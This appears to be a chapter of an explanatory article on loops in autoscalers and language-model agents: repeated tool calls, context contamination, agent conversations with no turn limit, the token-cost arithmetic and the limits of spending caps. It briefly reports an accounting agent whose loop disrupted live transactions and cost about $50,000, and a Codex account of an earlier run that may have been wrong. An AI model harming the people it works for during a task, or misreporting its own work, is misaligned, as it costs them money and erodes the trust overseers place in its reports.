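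If the measurement is one check old, it still shows 200 per server after the ten new servers have started, so the autoscaler doubles the number of servers again, to 40. By the time the measurement shows the excess, the number of servers has already changed, and the autoscaler corrects for an outdated number. In the table, the autoscaler applies the rule with no other safeguard.

| Check | Servers, current measurement | Servers, measurement one check old | Servers, measurement two checks old |
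|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| 4 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5 | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| 6 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 7 | 20 | 20 | 3 |
| 8 | 20 | 40 | 2 |
| 9 | 20 | 40 | 4 |
| 10 | 20 | 20 | 27 |
| 11 | 20 | 10 | 270 |
| 12 | 20 | 10 | 1,350 |

A delay of one check makes the number of servers swing between 10 and 40 indefinitely, repeating every 90 seconds. With a delay of two checks, the swings grow, and after three minutes the rule's target reaches 1,350 servers when 20 are enough. Traffic stays constant throughout. The missing signal is the effect of the autoscaler's own last correction, and the resource consumed is servers, or the money to rent them. Users also suffer in the troughs, when only two servers are running and 20 are needed.

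Kubernetes has several safeguards against such swings, which its developers call "thrashing" or "flapping". When the autoscaler is about to add servers, it counts those still starting up as idle, which makes the increase smaller. By default, it also ignores differences of up to 10 percent from the target. In an example from Kubernetes' *Configurable tolerance for HPA*, 100 servers running 7 percent above target would otherwise become 107. Before removing servers, the autoscaler uses the highest number it calculated in the last five minutes. Adding just this last rule to the earlier example makes both delayed cases settle at 20 servers within about six minutes, after peaks of 40 and 80. The operator pays for the unneeded servers in the meantime. A configured maximum limits growth even when the measurements are wrong.

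These safeguards depend on the measurement at least moving in the right direction. During an outage at the messaging company Slack in January 2021, it did not. As Surfing Complexity's *Slack's Jan 2021 outage* (2021) explains, an overloaded network was dropping data, so Slack's web servers spent more time waiting and less time computing. The autoscaler treated the low processor use as low demand and removed servers. A second rule, based on the number of threads (tasks in progress) stuck waiting, then led the system to try to add 1,200 servers in 14 minutes. According to Slack, the program that prepared new servers depended on the same failing network, so the expansion did not work as intended.

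### Saturation and missing termination

A retry storm needs a saturated resource and enough clients to keep it saturated. A single client that waits for each answer before sending another request is rarely enough, because it has only one request outstanding at a time. A mail loop or a self-triggering function needs only a closed path, on which the result of an action causes the same action again, and missing termination, meaning that no working limit stops the loop. It can occur without many clients or a saturated resource.

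Extra capacity, which can end a retry storm, doesn't end these loops. With more concurrency, a self-triggering function can run more copies at once, and Knight's router could have lost money faster on faster exchanges. Longer waits between attempts give a saturated server time to recover, but they only slow these loops. If Ann's and Ben's responders each waited an hour before answering, they would still exchange 24 messages a day until someone stopped them.

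A loop with no stopping condition can also saturate a system. If a function that triggers itself uses all of an account's concurrency, Lambda can reject calls to the account's other functions. The programs making those calls may then retry, which can cause a retry storm that continues after the loop has stopped.

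## Why a language-model agent repeats the same step

An agent stops when the model replies without a tool call, a signal that a mail responder lacks. But the model may never give such a reply, and the program may have no backup limit or have one in the wrong place. An agent can therefore repeat a step because of the program's code, the model's choice of action, the text the model receives, or another agent.

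### No limit covers the repeated path

Hou and colleagues, who found 68 agent loops without an effective limit, also recorded how each loop arises. Their program, IAL-Scan (from "infinite agentic loops"), reads Python code without running it. It looks for paths on which an agent could call a model, a tool or another agent and then return to the same point. It then checks whether a limit covers the whole path. An exit that depends on what a model or tool returns doesn't count as a limit.

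The search found 340 candidates in 264 projects. A language model filtered out those that looked harmless, which left 74 reports. Two of the researchers checked every report by hand and confirmed 68. In the other six cases, IAL-Scan had missed an existing limit. One of these programs, for example, relied on its framework's default limit of three iterations.

| What the loop repeats | Loops | Projects |
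|---|---|---|
| Retries after an error or a rejected output | 17 | 10 |
| Tool calls | 16 | 11 |
| A conversation among several agents | 14 | 13 |
| A workflow whose later steps lead back to earlier ones | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that re-enter the process that handled them | 7 | 2 |
| One agent running, delegating to or evaluating another | 5 | 4 |

LiteRAG, one of the affected projects, requests a plan from a model and repeats the request until a parser can read the answer. Suppose the model puts a sentence of explanation before the plan. The parser fails, the program discards the error and calls the model again, and the new answer begins with a similar sentence. The program also starts over if the parser succeeds but a later check rejects the plan. This loop has no retry cap, timeout or token budget. An occasional malformed answer adds only one call, but the program runs indefinitely if the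 model formats every answer in the same unreadable way.

A program can also loop despite having a limit, if the limit is inside the part that repeats. Suppose one agent writes a report in at most ten steps, and a second agent evaluates the report and sends it back until it is good enough. Each time the report comes back, the writing agent starts a new run and its step count resets to zero. After 50 rejections, it may have taken 500 steps without exceeding its limit in any run. Hop counts in mail headers have the same weakness. To stop the loop, the developer has to limit the number of evaluations or apply one step limit across all runs.

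The 68 loops could occur, but the researchers didn't measure how often a model would fail to produce a readable plan ten times in a row. The 47 affected projects, about 0.7 percent of the 6,549 repositories, can't show how common the fault is, because the sample contains only Python applications built on eight frameworks and IAL-Scan misses some loops. The researchers found seven more loops by examining alerts from two other methods, which they ran only on the 264 projects with candidates. The filtering also varies between runs, and two repeats with the same settings kept 64 and 60 of the 68 confirmed loops.

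IAL-Scan also leaves out every loop that has a working limit. An agent that repeats one search twenty times and then reaches its limit of twenty steps has wasted the whole run, but its code has no fault that IAL-Scan would report. Explaining that run requires finding out why the model kept requesting the search.

### Stopping depends on the model's output

In 26 of the 68 loops, the only exit condition depends on the model. One of these loops is in a virtual assistant that NVIDIA publishes as a template for developers. If the model's reply contains neither a tool call nor usable text, the program adds the instruction "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and calls the model again. It repeats this after each such reply, lengthening the context every time, without a limit on the number of passes.

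A language-model agent can repeat a tool call even when it already has the answer. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) counts a step as a repeat when the agent makes the same tool call as before, with the same arguments, and gets the same result. In one of the paper's runs, the agent had to count clusters of online servers on a grid, using one tool to find the next unvisited server and another to mark a server as visited. The agent searched from row 3, column 0, and received a server's coordinates. The search tool worked correctly, but the agent didn't mark the server as visited, so two more identical searches returned the same coordinates. The agent later marked the server and moved on.

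A language-model agent repeats a step partly because it has lost track of what it has done. Chen and colleagues took 300 histories from runs of Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, and cut each off just before the agent's next action. They made two versions of every history, one with the latest tool call and its result and one without, and sampled the next action eight times from each. The agent repeated the call in 48.8 percent of samples when the call and result were missing, compared with 3.3 percent when they were included.

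Summarizing the context can remove the record of earlier steps. On CodeGym, a collection of tasks that need many tool calls, 29.0 percent of Qwen3-8B's runs contained at least one repeat when the model received the full history. The share rose to 57.3 percent when the program summarized the history each time it passed 4,096 tokens, and to 64.7 percent with a threshold of 2,048 tokens. These thresholds are very low. An agent with a large context window would need summaries much less often, so its repeats may not increase by the same amount.

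Lost records don't explain all the repeats, because nearly three runs in ten contained one even when nothing was missing. In a quarter of the runs with summaries, the agent repeated a call that was still in its context verbatim. When Chen and colleagues used summaries that listed every past action, between 52.0 and 62.7 percent of runs still looped, about as many as with ordinary summaries. Unlike a mail responder, Qwen3-8B often repeated a call even though it had the information it needed to avoid doing so.

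It is less clear why a model repeats the same step. *Agents of Chaos* cites earlier work that traces loops in reasoning models to an aversion to harder but correct actions. That would fit an agent that keeps running an easy search instead of taking the next step, but Chen and colleagues' measurements don't test this explanation.

### A permanent error treated as a brief one

Suppose an agent tries to read a file but has the path wrong, and the tool returns an error saying that no such file exists. The agent sends the same call again. A retry may work after a dropped connection, but here it returns the same error because neither the path nor the disk has changed.

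According to *ChromaFlow* (Mittal, 2026), retrying only uses up time and money when the error is a missing file, an unavailable provider, a command that fails every time or an execution timeout. Timeouts are the hardest of these to classify because the error message may be the same whether or not a retry could succeed. In a retry storm, a request times out because the server is busy, and the same request would succeed when the server is less busy. A program that needs ten minutes of computation but has a one-minute limit will time out every time the agent runs it.

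ChromaFlow is an agent system that plans, searches the web, reads documents and runs code. Mittal tested it on the 53 easiest validation questions of GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, first in a baseline version and later in a "recovery" version with more planning and more machinery for using tools.

| | Baseline | Recovery version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of 53 | 29 | 27 |
| Tracebacks (error reports from crashed code) | 62 | 141 |
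| Mentions of timeouts in the logs | 769 | 939 |
| Mentions of tool failures in the logs | 170 | 282 |
| Estimated cost | $197 | $232 |

The drop in accuracy is too small to mean much. Six answers changed from right to wrong and four from wrong to right. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about three times in four. A later run under stricter controls, with one search provider fixed in advance, got 30 questions right, a result that chance could also explain.

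The rise in errors is larger, and it fits Mittal's view that the recovery version spent its extra effort on calls that could not succeed. It doesn't establish that view, because Mittal ran each version once, with different random seeds, and changed much more than the handling of retries. Errors were counted by their mentions in the logs, so one timeout may be counted several times. The number of attempts at whole questions rose only from 57 to 58, so any additional repetition must have happened within attempts, and Mittal doesn't report how many failed calls were repeats.

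In *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026) examined repeated calls by agents that were diagnosing faults in simulated IT systems. With GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, about 12 percent of tool calls duplicated earlier ones. In the vast majority of these cases, the agent had sent a failed call again without correcting it. The researchers found no evidence that the agent was usefully returning to the same data with a new hypothesis, as an engineer might.

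The resemblance to a retry storm is superficial here. A call with a wrong argument fails even on an idle server, and repeating it doesn't make it more likely to fail, so backoff only delays the next failure.

### Failed attempts that stay in the context

A retry in ordinary software usually resends the same request, so its success depends only on the state of the server and the network. An agent's next attempt starts from a different input, because the context now includes the failed call and the error message. Developers keep both there so that the error message can help the model correct itself.

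An agent's record of its earlier steps can also lead it to repeat a mistake. Suppose a booking tool expects the date "2026-03-04" and the agent writes "4 March". The tool reports an invalid date. The context now contains the correct instructions, the error, and one complete example of a booking call, which has the wrong date format. Language models tend to continue patterns in their context, so the model may copy the failed example and write "4 March" again, which would add a second bad example to the context.

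Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, offers a mathematical model of this effect, which he calls context contamination. A task consists of *T* tool calls, all of which must succeed. In the first attempt, each call fails with probability *ε*₀. After a failed attempt, the agent starts the task again with the failure still in its context, and each call now fails with a higher probability *ε*₁. The chance that a whole attempt succeeds is therefore

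*p*₀ = (1 − *ε*₀)<sup>*T*</sup> for the first attempt and *p*₁ = (1 − *ε*₁)<sup>*T*</sup> for each later one,

and the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*₀)(1 − *p*₁)<sup>*K*−1</sup>

Two strong simplifications in the model are that calls within an attempt fail independently and that contamination is either present or absent, so a fifth failure does no more damage than the first.

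Yang's evidence comes from Verdent, a company that sells a coding agent. Verdent reported that its agent solved 76.1 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks, on the first attempt and 81.2 percent within three attempts. If attempts were independent, the agent should have solved 98.6 percent within three. Yang's formula matches the reported 81.2 percent if each later attempt succeeds only 11.3 percent of the time. Assuming eight calls per task, each call would then be about seven times as likely to fail after a failed attempt as before it. The agent would need 15 attempts to solve a task with 95 percent probability, compared with 3 if attempts were independent.

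The close fit is no evidence for the theory, because Yang adjusted two numbers, *p*₀ and *p*₁, to match two reported percentages. An account without contamination fits equally well. If the agent can never solve 18.8 percent of the problems and has a 93.7 percent chance of solving each of the others on any attempt, whatever happened before, it will solve 76.1 percent at the first attempt and 81.2 percent within three.

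Yang's comparison with two other agents, USEagent and OpenHands, makes it hard to dismiss task difficulty as an alternative explanation. Both agents started every attempt afresh, so earlier failures could not have influenced them, yet their results were even further from what independent attempts would have given. USEagent solved 33.2 percent of its tasks in one attempt and 49.5 percent in five, where independent attempts would have given 86.7 percent. Yang attributes that gap to tasks that are hard every time, which he says his model doesn't cover. But Verdent's tasks presumably also differed in difficulty, and the two reported percentages aren't enough to separate the effect of difficulty from that of contamination.

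Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, removes this confusion by keeping the task fixed and changing only the context. He took situations in which a particular call would fail and calculated how likely a model was to write that call, both before the attempt and after the call and its error message had joined the context. In symbols, with *C* for the earlier context, *a* for the failed call and *e* for the error, the change is

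log P(*a* | *C*, *a*, *e*) − log P(*a* | *C*)

After a call failed, all six models that Gumaan tested became more likely to make the same call again, although a useful error message should make them less likely to. The increase appeared in at least 90 percent of the individual situations. Among four possible actions, the probability of the failed call rose from 0.06 to 0.54. When the model always wrote its most likely token, it produced that exact call in 19 percent of situations after the failure and in none before it.

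Gumaan then replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that gave no hint of success or failure. The failed call still became much more likely, and 83 percent of the whole effect remained. So most of the harm came from the wording of the call, which the model tended to copy. The error message made little difference, slightly raising the probability of repetition in simulated tool use and slightly lowering it in program repair.

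The neutral acknowledgement comes close to a test for metastability under the broader definition. It removes the error that would have triggered the repetition but leaves the agent's earlier call in place, and the call is still more likely than before. However, Gumaan measured only the next action, and a metastable state has to sustain itself over many. His models had only 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, and the copying effect was weaker in the larger ones, so a much larger model might not show it. He also constructed the failed calls from standard mistakes rather than using mistakes the models had made.

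Clearing the context before every retry was the worst method for preventing repetition in Gumaan's experiments. It produced 2.6 times as many exact repeats as leaving the failure in place, and the agents completed no more tasks. Yang recommends this method, since deleting old failures should help if they cause new ones, but Yang's proof assumes that clean attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. A model that always writes its most likely token will make the same call whenever it receives the same context, so deleting the failure brings back the conditions that produced it. Replacing the failed call with a short description of what went wrong worked better, because it changed the context without giving the model a string to copy.

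Deleting text from the context can still help when later steps don't depend on it. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes "self-conditioning", in which a model makes more errors when its context contains its own earlier errors. In that study, a 12-billion-parameter model performing a long series of simple steps stayed accurate for longer when it saw only its most recent steps. Asking the model to check its own work did not fully remove the effect. Each of those steps needed only the latest state, whereas the agent in the server search needs the record of its last call to know that it has already made that call.

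Changing what the model sees may break a loop even when the change carries no information. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) reports that an agent acting on a physical problem fell into fewer loops when its observations contained random errors. Trials with more looping also succeeded less often. A deterministic model tends to repeat an action when its observations stay the same, and random errors make them differ. This finding is a correlation, and false observations are not a sensible general remedy, but it is consistent with Gumaan's conclusion that the context has to change after a failure.

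### Two agents that answer each other

Agents can keep exchanging messages even if every run ends properly. Suppose one agent writes a text, another reviews it, and the program passes each agent's reply to the other as a new message. The reviewer approves the text and offers further help. The writer thanks the reviewer and offers to make any changes. The reviewer answers that none are necessary and wishes the writer luck. Each reply is plain text without a tool call, so it ends that agent's run after one step, well within any step limit, but it also starts a new run of the other agent.

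This is the loop between Ann's and Ben's out-of-office responders, except that language models can read the message and recognize a farewell. Some frameworks use this ability, such as AutoGen, a framework for conversations among agents, which lets the developer define what counts as a closing message and ends the conversation when one appears. If the model doesn't write such a message, the conversation continues. A limit on the total number of turns ends the conversation whatever the agents write, but Hou and colleagues found 14 conversations, in 13 projects, that had no such limit.

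Unlike an exchange of automatic mail, an exchange between agents also requires more processing per reply as it goes on, because each agent usually receives the whole conversation again before it replies. If each message has 200 tokens, the agents receive about 990,000 tokens over 100 messages, although the conversation itself contains only 20,000.

Agents can also pass work back and forth. If a writer agent and a reviewer agent can each delegate a task to the other, neither has to complete it. Hou and colleagues cite a 2024 report from a user of CrewAI, a framework for teams of agents, who encountered an endless loop after allowing delegation. According to *Agents of Chaos*, Cemri and Pan (2025) found circular exchanges between agents in recorded runs of systems built on seven frameworks.

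### How often models repeat steps

Cemri and Pan's MAST classifies 14 kinds of failure in systems with several agents, based on 1,642 recorded runs. Repeated steps were the most common kind, at 15.7 percent. Failing to recognize that a task was finished, or when to stop, made up another 12.4 percent, compared with 6.2 percent for stopping too early. The 14 percentages add up to 100, so they are shares of all failures and don't show what proportion of runs contained a repeated step. The runs used older models, including the GPT-4 series and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

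More recent studies give rates for particular models, but each counts something different. *DeLoop* counts runs with at least one repeated call and result. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) looks for the same call in three or more consecutive steps. In *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (2026), the model has to reach one Wikipedia article from another by following links, and a loop is a return to an article it has already visited. *TIDE* (2026) measures how much agents repeat wrong actions in several simulated environments.

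| Study | Model and conditions | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, full history | 29.0 percent of runs |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, summarized history | 57.3 percent of runs |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen3-32B, summarized history | 38.5 percent of runs |
| *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* | Two unnamed models | 12.4 and 28.9 percent of samples |
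| Jha and colleagues | GPT-OSS-120B | About 12 percent of tool calls |
| *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* | Gemini 3 Pro, easy tasks | 13 percent of tasks |
| *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* | Kimi K2 and Llama 3.3 70B, medium tasks | 73 percent of tasks |
| *TIDE* | Qwen3-4B-Instruct, one environment | Loop rate of 32.0 percent |

Measured rates of repetition depend as much on how repetition is defined as on the model. Chen and colleagues count a run even if it contains only one repeat, so their rates include many agents that soon recovered. A rule that compares calls but ignores their results can count progress as repetition. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* gives the example of an agent that typed "HEAD NORTH" three times, but these were different steps if each command moved the agent one square north.

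Most of the evidence suggests that stronger models repeat themselves less. *TIDE* reports that larger models within a family loop significantly less than smaller ones, and that the very large DeepSeek and Gemini models hardly loop at all. In Chen and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-32B also looped less than Qwen3-8B when histories were summarized. Jha and colleagues counted 86 cases of step repetition for GPT-OSS-120B and 36 for the more accurate Gemini 3 Flash.

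Models recover from loops less often on harder tasks. On the easy tasks in *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark*, Gemini 3 Pro recovered from 62 percent of its loops, often by recognizing an article it had already seen and choosing another route. On the hardest tasks, the best recovery rates were 12 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 10 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, and most models hardly ever recovered. On the medium tasks, Kimi K2 and Llama 3.3 70B looped equally often, but Kimi K2 recovered nearly twice as often.

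Missing history also affects strong models. Chen and colleagues compared three Gemini models with and without summaries. Gemini 3.1 Pro looped least with the full history, but its loop rate was 2.9 times as high in runs where the program had summarized the history. That ratio probably exaggerates the effect, because it compares all the full-history runs with only those that grew long enough to need a summary, and longer runs have more opportunities to repeat a call.

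A model's size may matter less than whether it reasons before it acts. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) summarizes the research on self-conditioning as showing that the effect doesn't depend on model size, but disappears when the model reasons before answering. Gumaan's copying effect, however, weakened in larger models, so the two may not be the same effect.

Runs with loops fail more often. In Chen and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48 percent of runs with a loop and 12 percent of runs without one. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 85 and 68 percent. Hard tasks could explain much of this difference, because they make both loops and failures more likely. Jha and colleagues found step repetition in 71 percent of Gemini 3 Flash's failed runs, but also in 59 percent of its successful ones.

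A better test is to remove the loops and see whether the agent solves more tasks. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on pairs of its own actions, matching each repeated call with the later action that broke the loop. The share of runs with a loop fell from 57.3 to 6.1 percent, but the share of tasks solved barely changed, from 25.1 to 25.9 percent. The same kind of training raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 37.7 to 44.8 percent, so some of its loops may have kept it from solving tasks. In the smaller model, the repetition was mostly wasted computation, since after training it took 4.7 steps per task instead of 15 and used about half as many tokens.

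## How repetition becomes a bill, and whether budgets stop it

Wasted computation costs money even when the agent eventually finishes its task. If the agent resends its history at every step, each repeated step costs more than the one before, so the bill grows faster the longer a loop goes unnoticed.

### The price of resending the history

An agent that starts with *p* tokens and adds *d* at each step sends, over *n* steps, a total of

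*np* + *d* · *n*(*n* − 1)/2

tokens of input. With the earlier figures of 5,000 tokens at the start and 1,000 added per step, the opening text accounts for only 500,000 of the 5.45 million tokens sent over 100 steps. A run of 200 steps sends 20.9 million, nearly four times as many.

OpenAI's *Pricing* lists its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, at $10 per million input tokens. Suppose an agent's first request contains 5,000 tokens, each step adds 1,000, and every request resends all the earlier ones. The input for the first step then costs 5 cents, the hundredth costs $1.04, and the first hundred together cost $54.50. Two hundred steps cost $209. The bill would be higher if the later requests counted as long context, for which OpenAI charges double. Output costs $50 per million tokens, but the total output grows only in proportion to the number of steps. If the model writes 200 of the 1,000 tokens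 that each step adds, its output over 100 steps costs $1.

Prompt caching greatly reduces these costs. With GPT-6 Astra, storing text in the cache costs $12.50 per million tokens, slightly more than ordinary input, and reading it back costs $1. If every request finds the earlier text in the cache, the higher price applies only to new text. Anthropic's discount is larger, since reading cached text with Claude Opus 5.5 costs $0.20 per million tokens, a twentieth of the ordinary price, which must therefore be $4. Storing text for five minutes costs 1.25 times the ordinary price.

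| Cost of input | 100 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, no caching | $54.50 | $209.00 |
| GPT-6 Astra, all earlier text in the cache | $6.65 | $23.25 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, no caching | $21.80 | $83.60 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, all earlier text in the cache | $1.59 | $5.16 |

Caching removes about nine tenths of the cost, but the cost still grows quadratically, so doubling the number of steps more than triples the bill. Bolin observes that the work of running the model grows linearly when there are cache hits. The price does not, because the provider charges for every cached token again at every step.

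The saving from caching also depends on the time between the agent's steps. If each tool call takes six minutes, text that Anthropic stores for five minutes expires before the next step, and Anthropic charges for storing the whole history again. A hundred steps with Claude Opus 5.5 would then cost $27.25, more than without caching. Anthropic also offers storage for an hour, at twice the ordinary input price. Making a looping agent wait longer between steps spreads the charges over more time but can make each step more expensive.

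Summarizing the history makes the total cost grow linearly with the number of steps. If the program cuts the context back to 10,000 tokens whenever it reaches 50,000, the average step sends about 30,000 tokens. At GPT-6 Astra's uncached price, a hundred steps then cost about $30, however long the loop has been running. The second hundred steps of the run without summaries cost $154.50. Producing the summaries also costs money, and Chen and colleagues found that summarizing made repeated calls more common, so an agent may take more steps.

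OWASP's 2026 list of risks, as quoted by SC Media, gives a steeper example, in which a turn costs roughly $0.001 at the start of a session and about $0.50 by the hundredth turn. In the example above, the hundredth step costs only 21 times as much as the first. For the cost to rise 500-fold at constant prices, each turn would have to add about five times as much text as the session began with. If the cost rises evenly, the hundred turns cost about $25 in total. OWASP points out that each request stays within its own limit, so only a limit on the total would catch the problem.

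By this arithmetic, a single agent can fairly easily waste tens or hundreds of dollars, but it would need a long time to run up a five-figure bill. At 30 cents a step, spending $50,000 takes about 167,000 steps, or 19 days at ten seconds per step.

### Reported bills

An accounting agent reportedly ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges in less than an hour. It entered a loop, made more than 15,000 expensive API calls (requests to other programs), and disrupted live business transactions. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) summarizes the case, which comes from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's security consultants. The case is the best evidence of a very expensive loop because Mandiant's report draws on observations by its own investigators and Google's. However, outsiders can't check the account because the company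 is anonymous.

Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, attributes further details to the same report. The agent looked for discrepancies in a global financial-services company's accounting ledger and could read and change the billing databases. It found a corrupted null value, a marker that normally stands for missing data. The tool it used to format the record failed, and the agent kept trying to correct it. If this is accurate, the agent treated a permanent error as a temporary one, as in Mittal's explanation of repeated tool failures.

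The figures work out to about $3.30 per call and more than four calls per second. At GPT-6 Astra's ordinary price, $3.30 buys 330,000 tokens of input. No model reads that much text and replies in a quarter of a second, so an agent making one such call at a time could not have kept this pace. Either many calls ran at once or much of the money went to paid services other than a model. Neither account identifies the services, so the case shows that a loop can be expensive but can't be used to test the formula for re-sent history.

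A sudden jump in calls and charges is not enough to show that an agent looped, because stolen credentials can produce a very similar bill. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports that a criminal with stolen API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer's programs, made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours. The victim owed nearly $1 million. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* describes a three-person agency whose Amazon bill was normally $10 to $15 a month. The agency was charged $14,000 for a single day after attackers stole its keys and used them to call Claude models through Amazon Bedrock, a service that sells access to AI models.

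In *AI makes mistakes, too*, Albergotti (2026), the technology editor of the news site Semafor, gives a first-hand account of a smaller bill. He had asked OpenAI's Codex agent to revive an ambitious project. The agent was on his computer at home, which he could reach only over an unreliable connection while he was travelling. It kept reviewing the same data. Each time his credit ran low, OpenAI automatically charged him another $5, on some days more than 20 times, until the total was just under $500. He had never set a limit on these charges, and OpenAI gave him no refund.

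The amounts Albergotti reports are more reliable than his explanation of the loop, because he could read them on his own statement. The explanation came from Codex, which had written the agent's instructions and told him that the agent had taken them "too literally". A model's account of an earlier run may be wrong, and he doesn't mention checking it against a log.

There was no spending cap in Albergotti's case, but a user of Google's AI Studio had one. In a forum post, *[WARNING] Deep Research Max stuck in 92h loop, spend cap failed*, the user describes setting a cap of €1, later raised to €8, and uploading a document of about 65,000 tokens to a research agent. The agent reported errors and showed no charges. Four days later, Google told the user that it had paused the service because of the cap, but by then the user was €138 overdue. The billing page showed more than 26 million input tokens.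 Google refunded part of the money.

The user suspected that the agent had processed the document repeatedly for 92 hours. That would fit the 26 million tokens, which equal 400 copies of the document, or one about every 14 minutes. But the user couldn't see what the agent was doing on Google's servers, and no one else has verified the account. One other user in the thread reported charges for requests that never finished.

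A provider can also raise a customer's spending cap. AIChief, summarizing reports in the technology publication The Register, describes a developer in Sydney who believed he had a cap of $250 and found charges of about 17,000 Australian dollars. Google had automatically moved him to a higher billing tier because of his account history, which raised the limit. The charges came from unauthorized use of a key, but an agent in a loop could have used the higher limit in the same way.

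### The $47,000 story and the incident counts

The most widely repeated story of an agent's bill is less reliable than any of these. Anhaia retells it in *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself* from a post on the blogging site Medium, which the news site Tech Startups picked up in November 2025. In the story, two of four agents working together on research began asking each other for clarification and continued for eleven days. The team found out when it received a $47,000 invoice. The spending was $127 in the first week, $891 in the second, $6,240 in the third and $18,400 in the fourth.

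Those four sums add up to $25,658, which leaves $21,342 unexplained. They also cover four weeks, which is longer than the reported eleven days. A fifth week of charges could account for the missing money, and the loop might have begun only near the end of the period, but Anhaia mentions neither possibility.

The weekly growth is also odd. If two agents exchange messages at a steady pace and resend the whole conversation each time, then by the formula above the second week should cost about three times as much as the first, the third five times and the fourth seven times. The published figures are 7, 49 and 145 times the first week's. To reach them, the agents would have had to speed up greatly or start more and more conversations, although longer contexts normally make each reply slower. The $47,000 figure shouldn't count as evidence of what such a loop costs, though someone may still have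 lost money. Agents can certainly get stuck in such an exchange, and Hou and colleagues found code that allows it.

The same $47,000 figure may have entered the statistics. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), a study by the security company Cyera, says its recommended spending limits would turn "a $47,000 incident into a $200 one". The researchers used a language model to clean and group 7,246 public reports of AI incidents between September 2023 and May 2026, reviewed the results by hand, and counted 188 cases in which an AI system did damage without an attacker.

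Their numbers disagree with one another.

| Category | Cases in the text | Cases in the chart |
|---|---|---|
| Financial harm | 19 | 10 |
| Deleted data or code | 65 | 69 |
| Disrupted services | 30 | 30 |
| Hidden corruption of data | 23 | 29 |
| Total | 137 | 138 |

The chart's bars add up to 138, but its caption gives the total as 137. The study's three main categories add up to 218 cases instead of 188, perhaps because some cases belong to more than one. Financial harm also includes trading agents that lost their owners' capital, so the number of runaway bills must be smaller than 19 and possibly smaller than 10. Halamish and Tokarev acknowledge that public reports favour dramatic incidents, so their study can show that such bills occur but not how often. People who lose $20 to a loop rarely report it, and a company that loses $50,000 may prefer not to.

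OWASP moved "unbounded consumption", its term for uncontrolled use of a model's resources, from tenth place in its 2025 list to sixth in 2026. SC Media links the rise to growing concern about exhausted budgets and more complex agents. The ranking is a judgement about which risks deserve attention and doesn't measure changes in bills.

To illustrate the OWASP entry, the security company Forcepoint simulated a research agent whose source kept returning more topics to investigate. Forcepoint set the price at 2 cents per tool call and the maximum at 500 calls. An agent without limits of its own reached that maximum, so its $10 cost follows from Forcepoint's settings. An agent with a limit on calls, a limit on how deeply it could follow new topics, and an automatic stop made one call for 2 cents. The simulation doesn't show whether the restricted agent could still complete a legitimate research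 task, and Forcepoint told SC Media that it had not yet seen this attack in the real world.

### When a cap acts too late

A spending cap stops work at a set sum, while an alert only reports that spending has reached it. (A retry budget is different and limits retries to a share of first attempts.) An alert helps only if someone reads it and can stop the agent in time. At the ledger agent's rate of spending, an alert set at $5,000 would have gone out after about six minutes, and every minute before somebody reacted would have cost another $800. Churchill concludes that companies need a ceiling that halts the agent, because a dashboard only displays money already spent. It also matters who receives the alert. Singh, a researcher at Forcepoint, told SC Media that security teams rarely watch cloud bills and finance teams rarely review how agents work.

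A cap can be late too, if it depends on billing data. Amazon's cost records lag behind actual use by up to 24 hours, according to InfoQ, and its budget tool compares spending with the limit using these delayed records. Even if the tool then blocks further use automatically, the customer owes whatever the agent spent in the meantime. The possible overrun is simple to calculate:

overrun = rate of spending × delay

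The next table applies this to four of the cases above, assuming spending continues at the same rate. The AI Studio user had expected a ten-minute delay.

| Case | Rate of spending | Overrun with a 10-minute delay | Overrun with a 24-hour delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger agent | $50,000 an hour | $8,300 | $1.2 million |
| Stolen keys, nearly $1 million | $125,000 an hour | $21,000 | $3 million |
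| Albergotti's agent on a bad day | $100 a day | $0.70 | $100 |
| AI Studio research agent | €1.50 an hour | €0.25 | €36 |

A cap that uses day-old data would have protected Albergotti quite well and the financial company hardly at all. An ordinary delay doesn't explain the AI Studio case, where an overrun of €130 at €1.50 an hour means the cap missed about 87 hours of spending. The charges most likely reached the billing system all at once at the end, as the user also thought, so the cap had nothing to measure while the agent was running.

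InfoQ recommends watching what an agent does instead of what it has spent. Amazon's activity log, CloudTrail, records a model call or the start of a new machine within minutes, about a day before the cost appears. This works well for unusual actions, such as starting very large machines. Another agent ran up a $6,531 bill that way while scanning the hobbyist network DN42. The method is harder to apply to model calls because each call in a loop looks normal. An operator has to set a threshold for the number of calls, which is only a rough guide to cost. 15,000 calls cost about $50,000 at $3.30 each, but $15 at a tenth of a cent each.

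Restricting which models an agent can use makes the price of a call more predictable. The agency with the $14,000 charge had built its chatbot to use Haiku, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, and expected to pay less than $100. But its keys gave access to every model on Bedrock. If the keys had worked only for Haiku, the attackers could still have made as many calls, but each would have cost less.

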